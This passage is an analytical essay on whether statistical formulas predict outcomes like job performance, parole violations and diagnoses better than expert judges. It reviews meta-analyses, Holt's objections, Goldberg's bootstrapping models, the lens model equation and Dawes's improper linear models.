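The most quoted result is for job performance, where the formula's .44 is more than 50% higher than the experts' .28. Under the stricter estimate of .40, the improvement is 43%. For advancement, the formula's lead disappears under the stricter estimate.

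Five of the nine samples on job performance avoid the problem because their formulas used unit weights. Averaged by sample size, these formulas correlated .32 with performance and the experts .22, and the formula predicted better in all five samples. This is probably the most trustworthy part of the evidence on hiring, and it suggests that the true advantage is closer to .10 than to .16. But four of the five samples are hard for outsiders to check, because three came from a personal communication in 1998 and one from Kuncel's master's thesis.

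The tie on other academic outcomes is an average of three small studies with very different results. In a study of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with success and the formula .54. This was the only one of the 25 samples in which the experts predicted better. The formula predicted better in the other two studies, and in one of them it correlated .40 with the outcome, compared with .19 for the experts. These results are weak evidence that the methods are equal.

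One of the job performance comparisons is also less direct than the rest. It compares the average accuracy of a formula in one meta-analysis of assessment centers (.45) with the average accuracy of assessors' ratings in another (.37). The two meta-analyses covered different people, and it is not clear whether the assessors had the information that went into the formula. Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge this and limited the comparison's influence by giving it only a typical weight.

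The practical value of a higher correlation depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose half of all applicants would do the job acceptably and a firm hires the top 30%. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, about 63% of the firm's hires will be acceptable when it uses expert ratings that correlate .28 with performance, and about 71% when it uses a formula that correlates .44. Hiring at random would give 50%.

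All of these correlations are probably too low, because supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, which weakens the correlation for any method. In an example from Kuncel and colleagues, correcting for this raises correlations of .25 and .30 to .32 and .39. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers related research, also found that averages without such corrections understate how accurate judges are.

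A second distortion is that employers observe the performance only of people they hired. Kuncel and colleagues expect that correcting for both problems would increase the formula's lead. That holds for unreliable performance ratings, which affect both methods alike, but is less certain for selective hiring. If a firm hired people largely on the assessors' overall ratings, nearly everyone it hired would have a high rating, which would reduce the assessors' correlation with performance more than the formula's.

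### Whether a tie should go to the formula

In the 2000 meta-analysis, the formula did better in 63 of 136 studies. If ties go to the cheaper method, as Grove and Meehl propose, that count rises to 128, or 94%. About half of the studies in which the formula was "equal or superior" are therefore ties, which count in its favor only because it is cheaper.

The judgment is often sound. In predicting college grades, for example, a clerk with a formula could replace many hours of interviews. Kuncel and colleagues add that experts are good at gathering information, so an organization could put the time it saves to better use.

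But a formula may save less than it seems to. If it uses a clinician's ratings, the clinician still has to examine the patient, and the formula replaces only the last few minutes of thought. In most fields someone also has to collect outcomes, fit the weights, test them on new cases and revise them when conditions change, as the parole researchers in Illinois found. This work is easily worthwhile for a prison system, but perhaps not for a firm that hires two managers a year. Kuncel and colleagues reply that a small firm can take its weights from published research or from the average opinion of several experts. That makes the formula much cheaper, although nobody has checked it on the firm's own applicants.

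A more serious problem is that the tie category includes any difference of less than 0.1 in either direction. Suppose a clinician detects a dangerous condition correctly 58% of the time and a formula 50%. Grove and colleagues would call this a tie, but few hospitals would accept the lower rate to save a few minutes of a doctor's time. An eight-point lead for the formula would matter just as much, and the distribution of results suggests that the formula is ahead more often.

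Two methods with the same hit rate can also make different mistakes, with one missing more sick patients and the other raising more false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and rules largely to how readily they classify a patient as ill. A hospital would have to know how much harm each kind of mistake does before treating the two methods as interchangeable.

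It is better to report accuracy and cost separately. The formula was clearly more accurate in a little under half of the studies. The ties are a good reason to use a formula when it is cheap to build and run, there are many cases, and the two methods make similar mistakes. In practice, though, cost has not determined which method people use. In a 1987 survey that Kuncel and colleagues cite, only 2% of the people who assessed individual job candidates relied on purely mechanical methods.

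## Whether clinicians were given a fair test

The psychologist Robert Holt thought most of these studies compared formulas at their best with clinicians at their worst. In *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958), he complained that researchers asked clinicians to predict things outside their normal work, such as college grades, from whatever data were on file. The clinicians often knew little about how the researchers would define success, and nobody told them how their earlier predictions had turned out. The formula's weights, however, usually came from past cases with known outcomes, so they were already fitted to the researchers' definition of success.

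Holt called this unprepared judgment "naive clinical" prediction and wanted researchers to test a "sophisticated" kind. Clinicians would first study the outcome to work out which personal qualities mattered. They would then choose interviews and tests to measure those qualities, and try them on a pilot group before making their actual predictions. Holt's data came from the Menninger Foundation, a psychiatric center in Kansas, where he and Lester Luborsky tried to predict which doctors would become good psychiatrists. He reported that such preparation improved the judges' predictions. That is a good reason to prepare clinicians, but it doesn't show that they would beat a formula that used the same ratings.

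Holt also stressed that someone has to use judgment long before the final prediction, to decide what to measure and how. Meehl's side mostly agreed. Dawes writes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. He compares experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players but know which ones are worth considering. He thinks people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

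By 1970 Holt was also suggesting that prediction might be a less important part of clinical work than understanding the patient. Dawes answers that understanding someone should bring at least some ability to predict what they will do. Grove and Meehl add that clinicians can't avoid prediction even if their aim is to change the patient. A therapist who chooses one treatment over another expects it to make a good outcome more likely, and that expectation can be right or wrong.

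### Separating observation from combination

In 1966 Jack Sawyer sorted 45 studies by how researchers collected the data and whether a person or a formula combined them. Data collection was clinical if it depended on someone's judgment, as in an interview, and mechanical if it did not, as with a questionnaire or a school record. The table gives each method's score against the others, from 0 if it lost every comparison to 100 if it won every one.

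| Source of the data | Clinician combines | Formula combines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical (interviews, observation) | 20 | 43 |
| Mechanical (tests, records) | 38 | 63 |
| Both | 26 | 75 |

The formula did better in every row. The last two rows also suggest that clinicians' observations contain useful information. A formula scored 63 with mechanical data alone and 75 with the clinicians' observations added. Clinicians scored 38 with mechanical data alone and 26 with both kinds of data. Sawyer concluded that clinicians could contribute most by recording their judgments in an objective form for a formula to combine.

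The comparison between rows is weaker than the comparison between columns, because different studies contributed to different cells and some cells held few studies. Counting wins also ignores how large each win was. A better test would combine the same clinical observations both by judgment and by formula.

In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists rated each biopsy slide on nine features they considered relevant, and then rated the overall severity. All 193 patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. According to Dawes, the correlations between overall severity and survival were all virtually 0, and some were in the wrong direction. With a sample this size, the margin of error is about .14, so the overall ratings were at most weakly related to survival. Einhorn's formulas predicted survival better, and Dawes and colleagues report that he validated them after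 developing them.

Useful ratings can add up to a useless judgment if they are combined badly. Suppose that two unrelated features each correlate .3 with survival, but one goes with a longer life and the other with a shorter one. If a doctor treats both as equally bad signs, the two effects cancel and the total has a correlation of 0 with survival. A formula that subtracts the harmful feature from the favorable one has a correlation of about .42. The pathologists may not have made exactly this mistake.

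Einhorn's study avoids several of Holt's complaints. The pathologists were examining slides, which is their normal work, and they had chosen the features. They could also see anything on the slide that the nine ratings left out. But Einhorn asked them how severe the disease was, not how long the patient would live. A pathologist might use "severe" to describe how far the tissue had changed, whereas the formula's weights came from survival times. Holt could fairly have objected that the formula was tuned to the criterion but the experts were not. Still, a severity rating for a fatal disease is of little use if it is unrelated to when the patient dies.

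Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger defended clinicians with the same distinction in *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004). They accepted that formulas combine information better, but objected that many psychologists had gone on to distrust anything a clinician observed and relied on questionnaires that patients fill out about themselves. A clinician who has spent many hours with a patient may notice things that the patient can't or won't report. Westen and Weinberger proposed that clinicians record what they notice on standard scales, which a formula can use like any other test scores. In one instrument that Westen helped develop, the clinician sorts 200 statements by how well they describe the patient.

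Some evidence suggests that clinicians can make such ratings consistently. *Agreement Between Clinician and Patient Ratings of Adaptive Functioning and Developmental History* cites a study in which clinicians rated how well patients were functioning overall, in their relationships, and socially and at work. Agreement between raters ranged from .85 to .89, where 1 is perfect. In another study, clinicians' ratings of their patients' intelligence correlated .70 with scores on a standard IQ test. The second result is more informative, because two raters can agree and both be wrong. Neither result shows that the ratings predict what will happen to a patient.

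Meehl would have had little reason to object to this, since he asked only how to combine such ratings. Grove and Meehl concede that coding loses some of the flavor of a narrative description, but doubt that it helps anyone predict. Westen and Weinberger were replying to people who read Meehl as saying that clinicians have nothing to offer.

### Judges doing their normal work

Holt's complaint about artificial tasks fits some studies much better than others. Goldberg's judges diagnosed patients they had never met, but the Pennsylvania parole interviewers were doing their ordinary job. The board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Even so, the interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with failure on parole.

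University admissions committees also make this kind of prediction every year. Dawes studied psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom faculty rated in 1969 on a five-point scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding". A formula based on an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 with these ratings on cross-validation, while the admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19. However, the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the second figure. With so few students, the committee's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −.2 and .6.

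Dawes later tested whether the Oregon committee recognized merits that applicants' grades and test scores did not reflect. He had found that a cutoff on the formula could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. Before the department adopted the cutoff, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed it. He then secretly included some who had failed it but seemed to have a particular strength of this kind. None of his colleagues noticed, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have any chance of admission.

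Dawes and colleagues explain that for every low-scoring applicant with a special strength, there was a higher-scoring one with a comparable strength. So reading the whole file did not change the committee's decisions about applicants below the cutoff. But the test measured only whether the committee agreed with the formula, so it can't show how the rejected applicants would have done at Oregon.

Holt's point about choosing the data applies less to a study by Robert Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers themselves requested the five financial ratios they used. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, which was good compared with most of the experts in this literature. A statistical method classified 82% correctly, or about five more firms.

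The best support for Holt comes from hospital studies. In a 1989 study by Brannen and colleagues, an intensive care specialist made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for seriously ill patients. The specialist had taken the patient's history, done a physical examination and reviewed the laboratory results. In another 1989 study, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors noticed valid signs during the examination that the formulas did not include. They add that APACHE-III, a later version of the scoring system, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did.

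If Dawes and colleagues are right, the doctors outperformed the formula because they had better information, and Meehl's claim about combining information still stands. But a hospital in 1989 did not have a formula that included those signs. It had to choose between APACHE-II and a doctor at the bedside, and the doctor was better. Holt was right that comparing whole methods, including how information is gathered, can give a different result from comparing only how it is combined.

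### Feedback, effort and tuned formulas

Leonard Rorer and Goldberg tested whether feedback would help judges distinguish psychosis from neurosis. They gave the judges sets of 300 new MMPI profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back, so that the judges could check each answer immediately. Even after about 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges matched the 70% accuracy of Goldberg's rule. They had received more feedback than most clinicians get in their work, so a lack of it can't be the whole reason they lost to the rule. Feedback might help more in tasks where people can see more than a profile of scores.

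The lack of feedback in these studies also partly reflects clinical practice. Grove and Meehl argue that a clinic could check its predictions by having a trainee or a clerk tally the hits and misses for a few hundred cases. Most clinicians do not do this, so they call clinical experience "a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when it comes from someone with a professional license. A study that gives clinicians no feedback may underestimate how well they could predict with it, but its conditions are fairly close to those in which they usually work.

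Another possibility is that judges in experiments do not try very hard, because nothing depends on their answers. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and held some of them accountable to others for their answers. Under certain conditions, accountability improved how people handled their confidence, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. Accuracy was related to "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys hard thinking. This is consistent with Holt's suspicion that the choice of judges matters.

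Cross-validation addresses only part of the complaint about tuned formulas. Even a cross-validated formula's weights are fitted to records of the outcome being predicted, which the clinicians may never have seen. A formula with equal weights lacks this advantage. When Dawes gave the three Oregon predictors equal weight, the correlation with faculty ratings was .48, higher than the .38 from fitted weights. So the formula's lead over the committee did not depend on tuning its weights, although someone still had to choose three sensible predictors.

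### What more information does to a judgment

Holt expected clinicians to do better with richer data. Stuart Oskamp tested a version of this idea in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), using the history of a real patient he called Joseph Kidd. The judges were 8 clinical psychologists and 24 students. They read about Kidd in four installments, starting with a few basic facts and ending with his time in the army and afterward. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behavior and attitudes and stated how confident they were in each answer.

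The judges answered 26% of the questions correctly after the first installment and 28% after the last. Each question had five options, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so by the end they expected to be right almost twice as often as they were. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

Oskamp used only one patient, Kidd, who may have been unusual in ways that made a fuller history misleading. The experiment is weak evidence that extra information never helps. It is better evidence about confidence, because the judges felt they were learning a lot about Kidd while their answers hardly improved. A clinician who feels sure after a long interview could easily be in the same position.

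Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson examined interviews directly in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013). They asked students to predict the grades of two fellow students for the coming semester. The participants knew both students' previous grade averages and some other background. They also interviewed one of the two, and could ask whatever they liked. Some interviewees answered honestly, while others secretly followed a rule that made their answers to yes-or-no and either-or questions effectively random.

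The interviews made the predictions worse. Predictions correlated about .3 with actual grades for students the participants had interviewed, compared with about .6 for students they had not met. Using the previous grade average alone would have done slightly better than either. Participants who had received random answers were as confident in their impressions as those who had received honest ones, and none of them realized the answers were random. In a later part of the research, people said they would rather have a random interview than no interview.

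Dana and colleagues think these results arose because people can make a coherent story out of almost any set of answers, and the story then distracts them from the information that predicts well. The results fit the finding by Grove and colleagues that clinicians did worse against formulas when they had interview data. They are stronger evidence than that finding because the same people made predictions with and without an interview. But the interviewers were untrained students, and past grades predict future grades so well that an interview could add little accuracy and could remove a lot. An interview might be more useful for predicting something that the records contain little information about.

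In 1979, the Texas legislature unintentionally created a test of professional interviewers. The University of Texas Medical School at Houston had interviewed and ranked about 800 applicants and selected its class when the legislature required it to admit 50 more students. Most of the higher-ranked candidates had gone elsewhere by then, so the school took the extra students from near the bottom of its list. Few of them had an offer from any other medical school.

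In *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (1987), Richard DeVaul and colleagues compared these students with the 150 the school had originally chosen. The two groups performed about equally well in their courses, clinical training and first year after graduation. About 82% of each group earned the degree. Most of the difference in their original rankings had come from the interviewers' impressions, not from their academic records.

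This is an unusually good test because schools almost never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. But with groups of 50 and 150, a real difference of up to about 12 percentage points in graduation rates could have gone undetected. All of the applicants had also been strong enough on paper to get an interview, so the result does not mean that the school could have admitted anyone who applied. DeVaul and colleagues showed that the interviewers' rankings had little value for choosing among qualified people, but they did not test how well a formula would have done with the same applicants.

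### The objections that remain

The narrowness of the outcomes is still a problem. Recht notes that Meehl's kind of prediction requires a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Researchers have tended to study grades, parole violations and diagnoses because institutions record them. A counselor who predicts grades no better than a clerk may still notice that a student is depressed or has chosen the wrong subject, but Sarbin's study didn't score counselors on that. The evidence supports using a formula to predict the outcome that researchers measured, but we can infer much less from it about whether to replace a person who also does other work.

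Many studies also used whichever judges and cases were easy to get. Melton's counselors were graduate students, as were most of Oskamp's judges. Using students probably matters less than Holt believed, since Grove and colleagues found that training and experience made little difference to how judges compared with formulas. But almost no researchers have chosen judges for their proven accuracy. Grove and Meehl reasonably reply that a clinician who claims to be an exception should keep a record of predictions to prove it. Researchers could also keep records of clinicians' predictions before deciding whom to test.

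Studies of people doing their normal work with all their usual information still make up a small part of the literature. Some research on violence does not record a clinician's prediction and instead uses a stand-in, such as a decision to keep a patient in the hospital. In a fairer design, clinicians would examine their own patients as usual, then record their observations and a prediction of a specific outcome. The researchers would give those observations to a formula and test it on new patients. Einhorn's study comes closest, but it covered a single disease, and the pathologists never predicted how long anyone would live.

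## Replacing a judge with a model of that judge

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires records of how past cases turned out, and often nobody has them. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rates the risk that each caller will attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened. In 1970 he proposed improving such ratings without outcome data by fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and then using the formula in place of the psychologist.

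Suppose an admissions officer sees the high school rank and test score of 200 applicants and predicts each one's grades on a scale from 0 to 4. A regression can find the weights that best reproduce the officer's predictions, just as it can find the weights that best reproduce actual grades. The result might be:

officer's predicted grade = 0.60 + (0.025 × high school rank) + (0.005 × test score)

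This formula is a model of the judge, and researchers call its use bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. If the officer gives test scores too little weight, so will the formula. But boredom or fatigue might lead the officer to predict 3.2 for an applicant on Monday and 2.7 for an identical one on Friday, while the formula predicts the same grade for both.

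Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson had already seen the effect in 1961. They trained people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and color, telling them the right answers as they went along. By the end, one person's judgments correlated .84 with the right answers, and a linear model of those judgments correlated .89. This is surprising because the true rule was not linear. The experimenters had made the significance of each cue depend on the others.

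### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Outcomes are needed to test whether a model of a judge predicts better than the judge, though not to build the model. Goldberg used the 861 MMPI profiles from his 1965 study, which 29 clinicians had rated on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 MMPI scales, then checked whether the clinician's ratings or the model's predictions correlated more highly with the patients' diagnoses.

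The model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on for 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%). But the average correlation with the diagnoses rose only from .28 to .31. The largest individual gain was .07, and the largest loss was about .01. Goldberg's five-scale formula, which did use outcomes, correlated .44 with the diagnoses, so modeling the clinicians closed about a fifth of the gap between them and that formula.

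A center that adopted the method would fit the model to early cases and use it on later ones. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, 86% of the models still predicted more accurately than the clinicians they were based on. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles, 72% of the models did, and the average gain was .02.

The results varied more between groups of patients, who came from seven hospitals and clinics. Ganzach (1998) explains in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* that some of the staff who made the official diagnoses had already seen the patient's MMPI results. Weighting each group by its size, the average model was about .02 less accurate than its clinician in the three groups where the staff had not seen the results (300 patients in all), and about .04 more accurate in the three where they had.

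Staff who used the MMPI may have weighted its scales much as the 29 clinicians did, which would make the clinicians' weights look better than they were. But there is little evidence for this. The clinicians did better in only one of the three uncontaminated groups, with 181 patients, and the models did better in the other two.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between an outcome and the person who judges it. In 1964 other researchers expressed this idea as an equation that shows when a model of a judge will predict the outcome more accurately than the judge does.

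The equation comes from two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcomes and the other predicting the judgments. Each regression splits what it predicts into a part that follows a linear formula and a remainder. Neither remainder is correlated with either linear part. A judge can therefore be accurate in only two ways: the two linear parts can agree, or the two remainders can. Adding up these contributions gives

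r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The judge's accuracy: the correlation between judgments and outcomes |
| Re | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues |
| Rs | How well a linear formula predicts the judgments from the cues |
| G | The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the judge weights the cues well |
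| C | The correlation between the two remainders, which is high if the judge knows something useful that the linear formulas miss |

The predictions of the model of the judge always match its formula, so Rs is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. The model's accuracy is therefore G·Re.

For a judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0.05, the first term of the equation is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. The second is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.714, or about 0.029, so the judge's accuracy is about 0.41. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model loses the 0.029 that came from the judge's extra knowledge but gains 0.162 by applying the judge's weights consistently.

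The judge wins if the extra knowledge is worth more than the deviations cost:

C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²) > G·Re·(1−Rs)

With the other numbers unchanged, the judge beats the model only if C is above about 0.28. A doctor who notices an important sign that is not among the cues might reach that level. At C = 0.4, the judge's accuracy would be 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the model. The judge needs much less extra knowledge to beat the model if the weights are poor. If G were 0.3, the model's accuracy would fall to 0.18, and a C of 0.1 would be enough.

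Something like this happened in Goldberg's group of 181 patients. The typical clinician weighted the scales badly (G = .24) but had a C of .19. The clinicians' accuracy averaged .20, and that of their models averaged .13.

C was also slightly positive over all 861 patients, at .08, so the clinicians knew something that the linear formulas did not capture. Ganzach traced part of this knowledge to the spread of scores across the MMPI scales that indicate psychosis. A patient with a very high score on one of these scales and a low score on another was more likely to have a diagnosis of psychosis than a patient with the same average but moderate scores throughout, because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. A similar rule applied to the neurotic scales.

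Clinicians who relied more on the spread of the psychotic scales tended to have a higher C. When Ganzach added both kinds of spread to a regression on Goldberg's five scales, the correlation between its predictions and the diagnoses in a second set of patients rose from .44 to .46. With the two sets of patients swapped, it rose from .41 to .45. Meehl's idea that the meaning of one scale depends on the others was therefore partly right, but the effect was too small to make up for the clinicians' other errors.

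### Results from other tasks

Two meta-analyses have used the lens model equation to compare judges with their models across many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, collected 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers. The judges' predictions correlated .55 on average with the outcomes, and their models' predictions correlated .64. The published article of the same title (2008) covers a slightly different collection, 249 sets from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

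These correlations are much higher than Goldberg's, largely because the outcomes were easier to predict. The best linear formula correlated .79 with the outcome on average, compared with .46 for Goldberg's diagnoses. The models' lead was .10 in laboratory studies, which made up most of the collection, and .06 in field studies. The lead was .11 for novices but only .01 for experts. Experts also had a higher C (.17, compared with .03 for novices), which suggests that they used valid information that a linear model discards. However, the experts and novices mostly judged different tasks, so expertise may not be the only reason for these differences.

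*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resemble real decisions and excludes studies in which judges received feedback. In 35 studies with 52 tasks, the models' average lead over the judges was .07, and it was again larger for novices (.12) than for experts (.03). One of the largest leads was over 98 psychology graduate students who predicted the first-year grades of other graduate students. The students' predictions correlated .33 with the grades, and the models did better by .17.

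Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the models were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but they list gains in only 35, no difference in 6 and losses in 11. At least one of the gains also looks like an error. Eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale with a correlation of .23, and the listed gain of .73 would mean that their models reached an almost perfect .96. An earlier review by Colin Camerer put the gain in that study at .08. The study is too small to affect the overall average much.

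The models were no more accurate than the judges in a study of four weather forecasters, whose temperature forecasts already correlated .96 with the actual temperatures. The forecasters could hardly have been that accurate if their judgments fluctuated much, so a model had little inconsistency to remove. The models fell furthest below the judges, by .14 to .19 in correlation, in a study where ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQs from the results of an inkblot test.

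### Correcting for measurement error

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger lead of .23 for a subset of the studies, using figures from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that were corrected for measurement error and other flaws. If .23 were right, replacing judges with their models would be far more valuable than Goldberg's results suggest.

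But the .23 lead is the models' corrected accuracy (.62) minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy (.39). Correcting the judges' accuracy as well raises it to .45 and reduces the lead to .17. In medicine, the same change reduces the lead from .36 to .23.

Even .17 is probably too high. Errors in the outcome records lower the judge's correlation and the model's in the same proportion. If correcting for those errors raises the judges from .39 to .45, it should raise the models from .46 to about .53, for a lead of .08. Much of the remaining increase seems to come from correcting G for the judges' unreliability. A model has already removed nearly all of that unreliability, so the correction counts the same improvement twice. The uncorrected .07 is a better guide to what an organization could expect.

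### Libby's loan officers

The best-known evidence against Goldberg's conclusion came from Libby's 1976 study of loan officers, who predicted bankruptcies from five financial ratios. Libby compared each officer with a model of that officer. According to Dawes, 77% of the officers were more accurate than their models.

Goldberg replied the same year that the financial ratios were highly skewed, with a few firms far from the rest. Suppose most firms have between one and three dollars of liquid assets per dollar of short-term debt, and one firm has 20. A loan officer would probably consider a firm with three dollars safe and the firm with 20 hardly any safer. A linear formula must treat the step from 3 to 20 as more than eight times as important as the step from 1 to 3, so it describes the officer's judgments badly. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios to reduce the skew and fitted the models again,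 72% of the models beat their officers. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the average gain as .03.

Rescaling the ratios did not require knowing which firms had failed, so a bank could do it before using the method. The bank could also check whether the rescaled ratios reproduced the officers' judgments better. But Goldberg rescaled them only after the raw ratios had given the opposite result, and the gain was small. The dispute shows that whether a model beats its judge can depend on how the researcher prepares the data. Of the two meta-analyses, Karelaia and Hogarth's includes Libby's paper, while Kaufmann and Wittmann's uses Goldberg's reanalysis.

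### How inconsistent judges are

In these comparisons, the judge and the model have the same cues, and the model's weights come from the judge. The model learns nothing from outcomes, so it can't win by knowing more. It wins by applying one set of weights in the same way to every case. (The judge's particular weights may not matter much, since Dawes found that even random weights with the right signs could do well.)

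Rs, which researchers often call "consistency", falls below 1 when a judge is inconsistent, but also when a judge perfectly follows a complicated rule that a linear formula cannot reproduce. A more direct test of consistency is to give people the same cases twice and correlate their answers. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* cites a review by Ashton in which this correlation, called retest reliability, averaged .78 for professional judgments and .73 in medicine. Real inconsistency may be somewhat greater, because people who remember a case can repeat their first answer.

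A judge's retest reliability limits how much a model can gain by removing random fluctuation. If the fluctuation is unrelated to the outcome, removing all of it divides the judge's accuracy by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of .78, accuracy rises by about 13%, so a correlation of .28 would become .32. That is close to the .31 that Goldberg's models achieved, so ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain a gain of that size. Goldberg had imagined raising the suicide center's predictions from .40 to .50, but that would require the psychologist's reliability to be as low as .64. At .78, the correlation would reach only about .45.

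The same figures can be used to estimate what else a model discards. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, Rs averaged .80, so linear formulas accounted for 64% of the variation in judgments. A reliability of .78 implies that about 22% was random, which leaves about 14% as a stable part of how people judged that the formulas missed. Some of that may be valid knowledge, like the clinicians' use of the spread between scales, and some may be stable error. The estimate is rough because the two averages come from different studies.

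A model of one judge keeps that judge's lasting peculiarities, but averaging several people's judgments reduces their effect. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 clinicians correlated .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .28 for the typical clinician. Averaging helps only to the extent that people disagree, and a gain of this size implies that two clinicians' ratings typically correlated about .6.

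Averaging the clinicians' judgments improved the correlation by .07, more than twice as much as modeling individual clinicians did. Modeling the average gave no further improvement, probably because averaging had already canceled most of the random fluctuation, and the correlation fell to .33. But averaging requires all 29 clinicians to judge every new patient, while a model of the average requires their judgments only once. That model was still more accurate than the typical clinician or the typical model of an individual clinician.

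The best individual model did better still, with a correlation of .43, almost as high as that of the formula Goldberg had derived from outcomes. Without outcomes, however, a clinic would not know which clinician to model. Goldberg looked for a dependable way to identify the right one and found none. For example, the clinicians whose ratings a linear formula reproduced best were no more accurate than the others.

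## Why simple formulas predict well

Quite different formulas have done well against experts, including regressions fitted to outcomes, models of a clinician's judgment and plain sums of points. This is partly because of how researchers score predictions.

### Scoring by averages

Recht bases his claim that statistical rules win "almost by definition" on an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald made in 1945. It starts by sorting people into groups with identical files, so that each group gets a single forecast. If a share q of the group has the outcome and the forecast is a probability p, the average squared error in the group is

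q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), because it depends only on the group. The rest is the squared distance between the forecast and the group's rate, which is zero when the forecast equals the rate, so that is the best forecast. A forecaster who states the correct rate for every group also has the best possible average over everyone.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 prisoners with identical files will reoffend. A formula that puts each man's risk at 30% has an average squared error of 0.21. A parole officer who randomly assigns half of the men a risk of 10% and the other half 50% has an error of 0.25. The officer's forecasts average 30%, but each one is 20 percentage points away from the group's rate, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the error. Inconsistency therefore increases error even when a judge has no overall bias.

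Other scoring methods can change the best prediction, but that prediction still depends only on the group's rate. Predicting that none of the 100 men will reoffend makes the fewest errors. But if missing a reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm, that prediction gets 90 penalty points, while predicting that all of them will reoffend gets 70. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of score determines the best procedure.

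A real formula has to estimate the rate, and estimating it from n earlier prisoners adds an error of q(1 − q)/n on average. The added error is only 0.002 with 100 earlier prisoners, but it is 0.042 with five, which makes the formula about as inaccurate as the officer. Small groups are normal. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow about two million combinations, and he had records of only 3,000 men, so most combinations had no earlier prisoners from which to estimate a rate. A practical formula therefore has to assume how the factors combine, usually that they add up, and Wald's argument doesn't guarantee that this assumption is good.

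Rates also change, as they did in Illinois. If half of the next 100 men reoffend, a formula that still predicts 30% has an error of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for someone who notices the change and predicts 50%. Recht replies that under Meehl's conditions, the formula would have any information about the change that the person has. But he warns that statistical rules often go out of date quickly. Technology companies constantly retrain theirs, while doctors may use the same risk score for decades.

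Finally, the officer may know something that is not in the file. Suppose that 25 of the 50 men the officer put at 50% reoffend, and only 5 of the 50 men at 10%. The officer's error is then 0.17, which is better than the formula's 0.21. If those numbers were 20 and 10, the officer and the formula would tie. So an officer with fairly modest private knowledge can beat a formula that has exactly the right rate for the file. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, the clinicians had extra information but still rarely beat the formulas. This result comes from the studies themselves and does not follow from the scoring method.

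Recht doubts that average performance should decide whether to use a formula. The people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and a family doctor or trial judge may consider benefits that nobody scores. He calls the contest "rigged" because it includes only questions that suit a machine. He also worries that professionals who constantly defer to formulas will lose their expertise. These are good reasons not to make predictive accuracy the only goal of a decision, but they give us no reason to think people would predict the scored outcome better.

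### How little the weights matter

Because a formula can't look up the rate for every combination of facts, its success depends on whether adding them up is a good substitute. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan tested how much care the adding requires by choosing the weights at random. They decided in advance whether each predictor should count for or against the outcome, then drew the size of its weight by chance. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five comparisons. Dawes gives the average correlations with the outcome:

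| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
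| Yntema and Torgerson's shapes | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

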